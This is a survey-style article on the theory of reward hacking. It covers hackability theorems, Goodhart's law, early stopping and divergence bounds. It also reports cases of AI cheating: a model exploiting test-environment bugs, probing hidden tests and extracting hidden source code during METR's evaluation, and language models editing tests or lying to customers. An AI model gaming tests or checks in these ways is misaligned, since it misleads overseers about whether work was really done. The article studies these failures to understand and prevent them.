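# Theoretical limits on preventing reward hacking by learned systems

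## Reward, proxy reward and what a guarantee would have to say

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, a program or a person assigns a number (the reward) to what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour with a higher reward becomes more likely. Designers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they reward a proxy for it, such as tests passed instead of working software, or a rater's approval instead of a true answer. Reward hacking occurs when a system increases the proxy reward but makes what the designers wanted worse. Researchers have studied mathematically when designers can rule this failure out, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what they want to rule out.

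The gap between a score and its purpose can be wide in current systems. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model finishes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated on some of them, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

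If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon comes out at about 11.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours. Throwing the cheating runs away gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400. So the same runs support estimates that differ by a factor of about 24, depending on how people label them, and METR regards none of the three as robust. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication; METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

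### Policies and returns

At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, possibly at random. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

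There is a second way to write the return, and most of the proofs use it. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Then, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

The return is a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts. Suppose a robot has one state, two actions (sweep and wait) and $\gamma = 1/2$. If it always sweeps, its visit count for sweeping is $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$. If it tosses a coin at every step, each action has a count of 1. With a reward of 3 for sweeping and 1 for waiting, always sweeping has a return of 6 and tossing a coin has a return of 4. Changing the rewards to 2 for sweeping and 4 for waiting leaves each policy's visit counts the same, but the returns become 4 and 6, which reverses the ranking.

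The true reward is the function that scores behaviour exactly as the designers would want, and the proxy reward is the one they actually train on. Under either function, a policy's return is the sum of the rewards in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. A proxy can therefore match the true reward everywhere the designers checked and still mislead, if training shifts visits towards states where the two differ.

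Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show this in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars move among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is sensible under ordinary driving because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. The true return fell from about −2,300 under human-like driving to about −57,000.

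### Failures that look alike

Blocking the ramps is ordinary reward hacking. The cars raised the average speed, and the reward function worked as written. Reward tampering, by contrast, means gaining reward by changing the process that computes or delivers it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent trained on the score could use the bug to set the score directly.

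The distinction between exploiting a loophole and tampering affects which remedies can work. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward function can in principle close a loophole, but tampering bypasses or alters the reward function itself. Skalse and colleagues think the distinction is somewhat imprecise and treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could penalise tampering whenever the state records its effects.

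Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the reward used in training and what the trained system comes to pursue. It can arise even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can suffer from a bad reward and inner misalignment at once.

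An agent that dies or gets stuck in the same game, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, is simply incompetent. The coin runner also scores badly, but its failure is different, because the improvements that usually fix incompetence can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model would likely reduce incompetent behaviour, but it could also help the system pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

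Researchers also use the term "reward hacking" more loosely than this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward tampering and goal misgeneralization (the coin runner's failure) among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. Grouping them is harmless in a survey of bad behaviour, but a theorem about proxy rewards doesn't automatically apply to an agent like the coin runner, whose reward was right.

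Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a related complaint about how people describe language models. They say that a model "reward-hacked" when it lies to a customer or edits the tests it was supposed to pass, but there is no reward to hack in deployment. He grants that the cheating may come from reward hacking during training. It may also come from a training process without loopholes that taught the model to pursue results so strongly that it later cheats where it can. By his narrower definition, GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct in the METR test was cheating and not reward hacking, whatever its origin.

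The best evidence on the origin comes from Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner's *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended, and compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This ties the later cheating to reinforcement learning fairly firmly, though some of the earlier models were too weak for the more complicated exploits. It doesn't settle Byrnes's question. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have practised similar exploits in training or may have generalised from innocent training runs.

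The theorems in this field concern the reward used in training. Applying them to a deployed model requires an extra premise about how training shapes later behaviour.

### Five kinds of guarantee

"Training on this proxy is safe" could mean several things. An invented example helps to keep them apart. A tidying robot earns its proxy reward from a camera that counts clear patches of floor, and it has four possible policies:

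| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Old program: tidies half the rooms | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough: puts everything where it belongs | 7 | 8 |
| Binning: throws out whatever is on the floor | 8 | 3 |
| Hiding: tidies some things, pushes the rest behind the sofa | 9 | 6 |

The most demanding guarantee is that no switch between any two policies raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. A proxy with this property is unhackable. The camera score is hackable, since switching from thorough tidying to hiding raises the proxy return from 7 to 9 and lowers the true return from 8 to 6. Skalse and colleagues use this standard because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through, or whether it will end at the best one. They also concede that it is arguably too strict, since "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a policy that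 solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would count against a dishwashing reward, even though no dishwashing robot is going to find that policy.

A guarantee can instead cover only the policy that maximises the proxy. Here that policy is hiding, which has a true return of 6 where 8 was possible. The shortfall of 2 is its regret, and this kind of guarantee sets an upper bound on regret. But regret doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to comparison with the best case for this reason in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They also reject comparison with the worst case, because that describes a malicious agent, while the usual worry is about an agent with a somewhat wrong objective. Their threshold for harm is what would have happened with no agent. They also want to distinguish degrees of harm below that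 threshold, since a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm but hardly caused a catastrophe.

A guarantee relative to a reference policy compares the trained system with a trusted starting point, such as the old program. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in true return below that of the reference. They argue that any definition needs such a threshold, because a mediocre result alone is not reward hacking. A definition must also exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, so they require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hiding passes their threshold, with a true return of 6 against the reference's 5, even though the camera score fails the test on every pair. The guarantee is less reassuring when the reference is poor, because a poor reference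 is easy to beat.

The fourth kind of guarantee holds with high probability over a distribution of cases, which may be homes, tasks or samples of training data. Suppose the table is right in 95 homes out of 100, but in the other 5 the sofa stands against a heater, so hiding starts a fire and has a true return of −50. "Hiding beats the old program with probability 0.95" is then true, but the average true return of hiding is $0.95 \times 6 + 0.05 \times (-50) = 3.2$, well under the old program's 5 (assuming the old program does equally well in every home). The probability doesn't account for how bad the remaining cases are. Marklund and colleagues use the average, taken over the designers' uncertainty about the environment and about their own preferences, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to its size.

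Last, a guarantee may hold only with unlimited data, or once the optimiser has found the best policy. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a programme for proving results about learned rewards, separates the question of whether training on human feedback would reach a good reward function if it ran forever from the question of how much data it needs. This separation is sensible because a guarantee about hiding, the maximiser, does not protect a run that stops one step short at binning, where the proxy return is 8 but the true return is 3, which is worse than leaving the old program in place.

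Real results combine these kinds of guarantee, for instance by guaranteeing improvement over a reference policy with high probability. They all concern the true return of policies that do well on the proxy, so they don't help with the coin runner, whose reward was correct but whose return on that reward was low once the coin had moved. The *Research Agenda* explicitly leaves this problem, inner misalignment, outside its scope.

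The best-known impossibility theorem in this area, by Skalse and colleagues, shows that the guarantee for every pair cannot hold under certain premises, including a rich enough set of policies. With only the four policies in the table, a proxy return of 1 for thorough tidying and 0 for everything else would satisfy that guarantee. The guarantee fails if we add a policy that chooses at random, tidying thoroughly one time in ten and binning otherwise. This policy's proxy return is 0.1, which is higher than the old program's 0, but its true return is 3.5, which is lower than the old program's 5. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) presents both the general impossibility result for large sets of policies and a corrected theorem that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for finite sets under a mild condition. Neither result concerns whether the policy that maximises the proxy beats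 the old program.

Assumptions about the reward can matter as much as assumptions about the policies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain. The first form of the bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution. The reward of one outcome then carries no information about the reward of any other, so a designer has to specify safe outcomes one by one. Human preferences plainly don't satisfy this assumption. The paper also argues that generalising across outcomes is unlikely to remove the difficulty, but that further claim needs its own argument.

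## When no gain in the proxy can hurt the true goal

In the tidying example, a proxy that was unhackable over four fixed policies became hackable once the robot could also choose at random. Skalse and colleagues proved the general rule that, over any rich enough set of policies, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all must either rank them all as the true reward does or rank some pair in the opposite order.

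### The definition and the first theorem

Hackability is a relation between two reward functions, given an environment and a set of policies. The two are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under the two functions. Otherwise they are unhackable. Ties are harmless under this definition: a proxy can give equal returns to two policies that the true reward separates, and it can separate two policies whose true returns are equal. The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward changes nothing.

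Some unhackable pairs of reward functions are uninteresting. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same return, so training on it can't improve anything. Two reward functions are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order, ties included, so a designer with an equivalent proxy already has the true ranking. A useful proxy would lie between these cases, tying some policies that the true reward ranks differently but never reversing their order. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, an Alignment Forum summary of the paper, Skalse illustrates this relation with two ordinary functions: $\tanh(x)$, which rises everywhere, and a function that is 0 for negative $x$ and equal to $x$ for positive $x$. The second function is flat for negative $x$, but it never falls where the first one rises.

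The first theorem shows that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on that set of policies are equivalent on it. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Examples are the set of all policies, the set of policies whose return is within any fixed positive distance of the best, and the set of policies that give one action in each state a probability of at least 99%. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state can be reached. It makes no further assumption about how actions lead from one state to another.

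The theorem allows proxies equivalent to the true reward. For example, doubling every true reward gives a proxy that is neither constant nor hackable. People sometimes leave this case out when they quote the result. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with proving that hacking is ruled out only when the proxy or the true reward is constant, and the abstract of the original paper is worded in much the same way.

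### Why a proxy with the right order still fails

Take one state and three actions, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 10, 1 and 0. Both functions put the actions in the same order. Now compare two policies, with returns given as the average reward per step:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the second action | 1 | 1 |
| First action 40% of the time, third action 60% | 4 | 0.8 |

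The mixture has a lower true return than the second action but four times its proxy return. This happens because the two reward functions space the actions differently. The second action has the same true reward as an even chance of the first or third action, but its proxy reward matches a mixture with only a 10% chance of the first. Any mixture of the first and third actions that gives the first a chance between 10% and 50% therefore has a higher proxy return than the second action but a lower true return. A proxy avoids such reversals only if its middle reward lies exactly halfway between the other two.

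Geometrically, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three actions. Since the return is a sum of probabilities times rewards, policies with the same return form a straight line. The line of equal true return through the second action's corner meets the opposite side halfway along, while the line of equal proxy return through that corner meets it a tenth of the way along. The policies in the wedge between these two lines are the reversals, and the wedge disappears only if the lines coincide.

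The same idea works with many states. Suppose first that a policy can toss a coin at the start and remember the result, and that the two reward functions are non-trivial and unhackable. Then some policy is best under both. Among the policies with the highest true return, pick the one with the highest proxy return. Any policy with a still higher proxy return would have a lower true return, which would be a reversal. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both. Now follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst with probability $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly. So any policy $\pi$ has the same true return as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$, and the same proxy return as the mixture at some $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them forms a reversal with $\pi$.

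For the second action in the example, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The mixture halfway between these values takes the first action 30% of the time. It has a true return of 0.6 and a proxy return of 3, while the second action has a return of 1 on both, so switching from the second action to the mixture raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. To avoid every such reversal, $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, and then the true and proxy returns rank all policies in the same order.

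The theorem itself covers stationary policies, which look only at the current state, and for these the coin-toss argument breaks down. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway. Tossing a coin once between "always go left" and "always go right" takes the agent to one end or the other, but tossing a coin at every step makes it wander. Their proof therefore works with visit counts instead of action probabilities. Anyone who knows the visit counts can recover the policy, provided that it visits every state:

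$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{F^\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} F^\pi(s,a')}.$$

Consequently, starting from a policy that gives every action some chance, any small change in visit counts that the environment permits can be produced by some stationary policy. The return is linear in visit counts, so the policies with a given return lie on a flat sheet, which corresponds to the line in the triangle. If the true and proxy sheets through a policy differ, some nearby policy lies in the wedge between them. If the sheets coincide near one policy, they coincide everywhere because the returns are linear.

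The return of an unhackable, non-trivial proxy must therefore equal a positive multiple of the true return plus a constant. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as equivalence up to scaling. With several states, the reward functions themselves can differ somewhat more. A designer can add a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it, suitably discounted, without changing the order of the policies. Designers use this technique, called potential shaping, to speed up learning, but they still have to know the true ranking.

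### Finite sets of policies

With a finite set of policies, there may be no two that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the agent can only choose one action and stick to it, the proxy is unhackable, because it ties the second and third actions but reverses no ranking. If the agent can mix actions, the proxy becomes hackable. Taking the first action 40% of the time and the third 60% gives a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 0.8, while always taking the second gives 0 and 1.

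The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises the first half of this example. It states that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Every strict ranking of two policies must reverse along the way, and the two policies must tie before they swap places. The reward function at the first such tie is the proxy, because it makes at least two policies equal that the true reward ranks differently, but reverses no ranking.

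That argument works only if the first tie doesn't include every policy. The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts, but it fails when there are exactly two, because a reward can only rank them correctly, rank them backwards or tie them, and tying them is trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, the sign of a single number determines whether the whole ranking is correct, reversed or tied. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, which seems fair, since three pure actions are enough to satisfy the condition.

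A bigger worry is that the unhackable proxy may be almost identical to the true reward, which is why Skalse doubts in his summary that the finite case is useful. Suppose that in the three-action problem all probabilities must be whole percentages. There are then 5,151 policies, and any two unequal true returns differ by at least 0.01. If the designer keeps the outer proxy rewards at 2 and 0, the middle one can safely be anywhere from 0.99 to 1.01, but at 1.02 the proxy is hackable. A network stored in a computer also has finitely many possible settings, so strictly speaking the second theorem applies to it too, but the room for error that it guarantees could be far smaller than in this example.

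Some infinite policy sets contain no open set, and a proxy can be unhackable on one such set and hackable on another. The proxy of 1, 0 and 0 remains unhackable if the agent may mix the second and third actions but must take the first always or never. If the agent may instead mix the first and third but not the second, the reversal above is possible. Skalse and colleagues leave the general case open.

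### Leaving terms out of a reward

Designers usually make a proxy by leaving things out. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it keeps every tie in the true ranking, adds at least one more, and reverses no strict preference. This is stricter than unhackability, which also lets a proxy break ties. Every simplification is unhackable, so the first theorem also rules out non-trivial simplifications when the set of policies contains an open set.

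Their example for the finite case is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, where a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable over the eight possible choices. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' value can also be either unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each room 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

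Skalse and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this: the omitted details together must not matter more than any single detail the proxy keeps. This is hard to satisfy when a reward has many small omissions, even if each looks negligible. The rule also assumes that the robot never acts at random. Among the eight fixed choices, no gain in the proxy that omits the kitchen lowers the true return. But if the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time, its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5 while its true return falls from 1 to 0.5.

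Sometimes the true reward can't be simplified, even over a finite set of policies. The paper's third theorem gives a test for this, which compares the variation across the whole set with the variation among policies that share a true return. The printed test seems to be off by one dimension, so it accepts some cases it should reject. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 1 for three pure actions, the test implies that a non-trivial simplification exists. None does, because a simplification must keep the tie between the second and third actions, and adding any further tie makes all three equal. The error looks like the one in the second theorem, and it doesn't affect the first theorem.

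Skalse and colleagues also apply their results to rewarding a system for a narrow task while leaving out the rest of human values. They argue that such a reward, treated as a proxy for those broader values, will invariably be hackable, so a reward function must either encode broad values or risk being hacked. The claim that a narrow reward is hackable holds for any set of policies with an open subset. The theorem doesn't cover how large the risk is, because that depends on which policies training finds.

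### Errors in a planner's model of the world

Even a perfect reward can lead to the wrong policy if the system plans with a faulty world model (its estimate of how likely each next state is after each action). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to world models. Two world models are exploitable if one gives some policy $\pi$ a higher return than another policy $\pi'$ and the other gives $\pi$ a lower return than $\pi'$.

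The earlier proof doesn't carry over to world models, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. An error about one step changes which states come up at every later step. The paper uses gradients instead. The gradient of a return is the direction in which a small change of policy raises it fastest. If two returns have gradients that point in different directions at some policy, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a reversal. The paper proves that if the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the two returns rank all policies alike. So on any set of policies containing an open set, two non-trivial world models either agree on the whole ranking or are exploitable. The argument doesn't depend on where the two returns come from, so it also yields the first theorem on reward hacking as a special case.

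The paper has no counterpart to the second theorem for finite sets of policies. Its counterexample has two states, and in each state one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The set contains three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes it in only one of the states. Every possible world model ranks the first policy highest, the third in the middle and the second lowest, so no world model can be unexploitable without also being equivalent. This result is less bad than the paper's abstract suggests, because in this task no error in the world model can make the planner prefer a worse policy. The paper leaves open which finite sets admit world models that are unexploitable but not equivalent.

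It does offer a guarantee of a weaker kind, which ignores small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states, taken over all states and actions. Write $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. A known result then bounds how far the return of any policy under the world model can be from its real return:

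$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

Suppose the world model ranks two policies backwards, and the gap between them is more than $\varepsilon$ both in the model and in reality. The errors in the two returns must then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, which is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Since $B$ grows with $h$, that condition holds as long as $h$ is no greater than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,\right).$$

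The paper calls this limit the safe horizon.

If the model error is 1% and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 1, the most that a single step can earn, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends the horizon to only 101 steps, because the horizon grows roughly as the inverse square root of the error. With a 1% error, planning 100 steps ahead allows reversals of almost 50, where the largest possible return is 100.

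The formula is tight because the paper constructs a pair of world models that reaches the limit. Typical pairs may have much smaller reversals. For two exploitable pairs with $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the theorem's limits of 8.79 and 8.52. In practice, $\delta$ is a harder problem because it is a worst case over every state and action. A model that predicts well on average can have a large $\delta$ because of one situation that was rare in its training data.

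### Hackable proxies in training

The usual objection is that the definition is too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "clearly too restrictive" and measure hacking against a reference policy instead. In a talk on the same work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw says that a policy reasonably close to optimal is probably fine. The three-action example supports their objection. The proxy with rewards of 10, 1 and 0 is hackable, yet the policy with the highest proxy return always takes the first action, which is what the designers want, so its regret is zero. If the third proxy reward is changed from 0 to 11, the proxy is also hackable under the definition, but the policy with the highest proxy return is then the worst one available, with a true return of 0.

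Skalse and colleagues partly anticipated this. They point out that restricting attention to policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because the set of such policies still contains an open set. This is correct, but it concerns only whether reversals exist, not how large they are. With the proxy of 10, 1 and 0, consider the policies whose proxy return is within 0.2 of the maximum. One of them takes the first action 98% of the time and the second 2%, for a proxy return of 9.82 and a true return of 1.98. Another takes the first action 98.8% of the time and the third 1.2%, for a proxy return of 9.88 and a true return of 1.976. Switching from the first policy to the second is a reversal that lowers the true return by 0.004. No policy in this set falls more than 0.04 short of the best true return.

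Their better reply is that training may never reach the best policy, which is why they compare every pair of policies. Training often settles on a mediocre policy, and it can jump suddenly to a new kind of behaviour. They suggest two ways to soften the definition: ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting each reversal by the chance that training encounters it. The first doesn't achieve much on its own. Over all policies, the proxy of 10, 1 and 0 allows reversals that lower the true reward by almost 0.8 (from always taking the second action to taking the first just over 10% of the time and the third otherwise), so any threshold lenient enough to accept this proxy would also accept many bad ones. The second looks more promising, but it requires a theory of which policies training is likely to encounter.

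A proxy can be hackable under the theorem even if a small gradient step on it would not lower the true return. Idealised gradient training moves the system's parameters in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. A small step in that direction lowers the true return only if the direction is more than 90 degrees from the gradient of the true return, but any nonzero angle between the two makes the proxy hackable.

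The three-action problem shows both possibilities. Give each action an adjustable score, and let the probability of choosing it be proportional to the exponential of the score, as language models do when they pick the next word. If $p_i$ is the current probability of action $i$, $r_i$ its proxy reward and $c_i$ its true reward, then exact gradient training on the proxy changes the true return at the rate

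$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(c_i - \bar c)(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar r$ are the average rewards under the current policy. For the proxy of 10, 1 and 0, only the term for the second action can be negative, and the other two always outweigh it. The true return therefore rises at every moment of training, from any starting point that gives all three actions some chance. The proxy is hackable, and this kind of training never hacks it.

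The best action under the proxy of 1, 0 and 0 is also the right one, but training on this proxy can temporarily lower the true return. If the actions start with probabilities of 1%, 79% and 20%, training raises the probability of the first action and, initially, the third, at the expense of the second, which is the most common. The true return drops from 0.81 to about 0.77 before climbing towards 2, so stopping early would leave the system worse than it began.

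The first theorem doesn't strictly apply to large neural networks such as language models. A language model's state is the text so far, and three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 already make 125 trillion states. A network with fewer parameters than that can express only a thin slice of all possible policies, and this slice doesn't contain the open set that the theorem requires. Reversals are still to be expected, because the gradient argument works for parameters as well as for action probabilities. Wherever the gradients of the true and proxy returns point in different directions, some small change of parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

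Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such a reversal occurs during training itself. They study language models trained on automatic checks, such as tests of a program, and assume that the checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The proxy return is $p$ and the true return is $p(1-q)$. Under idealised gradient training, the path contains a pair of policies of the kind that Skalse and colleagues describe if and only if, at some moment,

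$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because accepted answers are getting worse, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers are getting through. For instance, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 20%, correct answers go up from 45% to 48%. If the wrong share rises to 30% instead, they fall to 42%. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model in which the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, so the condition is not just a theoretical possibility.

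Skalse and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reward functions learned from human judgements are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem does imply that a learned reward is hackable if it is even slightly wrong and the set of policies is rich enough. But a hackable reward isn't necessarily unsafe to optimize, as the proxy of 10, 1 and 0 shows. They give sounder practical advice, which is to treat training on such a reward as a way to produce a candidate policy in a controlled setting, and to validate that policy before deploying it.

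## How hard an imperfect reward can be optimised safely

A hackable proxy may still be worth training on if training stops early enough, or if the policy is kept close to one that people already trust. Both approaches are responses to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Exam marks, for example, track what students know until the students have enough reason to cheat. If the law holds for a proxy reward, training on it should raise the true return at first and then lower it.

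### Why the true return rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. A return is a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, the direction in which its return rises fastest. The visit counts that policies can produce fill a flat-sided solid. Once we remove the parts of the true and proxy directions that no choice of policy can affect, the angle between them measures how much the two rewards disagree. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

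Idealised training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy direction, and the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and true directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually training reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true direction, the true return falls.

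Suppose there is one state and three actions, with true rewards of 1, 3 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The angle between them is 60 degrees. If training starts from a policy that chooses at random, it goes through these stages:

| Stage | Probabilities of the actions | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Training reaches the edge | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
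| End | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

At first, training moves probability away from the third action, which both rewards rank last. Once that action has no probability left, training can raise the proxy return only by moving probability from the second action to the first, which lowers the true return.

The proxy return rises more slowly, per unit of distance in visit counts, each time this idealised training changes direction. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the designers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they should stop before the first step for which

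$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{steepest possible slope}).$$

In the example, the steepest slope is 2.16 and $\sin 60°$ is 0.87, so the threshold is 1.87. The slope is 2.16 on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it, so training stops at the edge, where the true return is 1.8. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but its formal statement of the rule is correct.)

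As long as $\theta$ is a valid upper bound, no step taken under this rule lowers the true return. If the slope also keeps falling throughout training, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path. This guarantee can hold for a hackable proxy because it covers only the steps of one training run, not every pair of policies.

The rule is pessimistic because it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. If the proxy in the example were exact but the designers knew only that the angle was at most 60 degrees, they would stop at a true return of 2.6 when 3 was available. Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping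 prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The researchers built the proxies, so they knew the angle between each proxy and the true reward. A designer would have to estimate it, perhaps by paying experts to judge the true reward on a sample of behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

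The best-known example of the same curve comes from language models. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained reward models (networks that predict the score a judge would give) on a "gold standard" reward function, and then optimised a language model against them. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise the results, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. Laidlaw and colleagues later found the same effect using a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. Unconstrained training on the small one cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model raised it to 16.81.

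### A bound based on chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on how a trained policy's true return compares with the reference policy's, which is their threshold for reward hacking. Let $r > 0$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Let $g$ be the trained policy's gain in proxy return over the reference and $G$ its gain in true return, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Then

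$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies. It equals the ratio of the trained policy's frequency to the reference's for each state and action, averaged over the trained policy's visits, minus 1.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. Under the reference policy, the error has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to a policy at divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So the error can account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

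Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the divergence is 0.25. The error can then account for at most $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ of the proxy gain. If the proxy gain is 0.4, the true gain is at least $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If the proxy gain is 0.2, the bound is negative, so the policy may be reward hacking.

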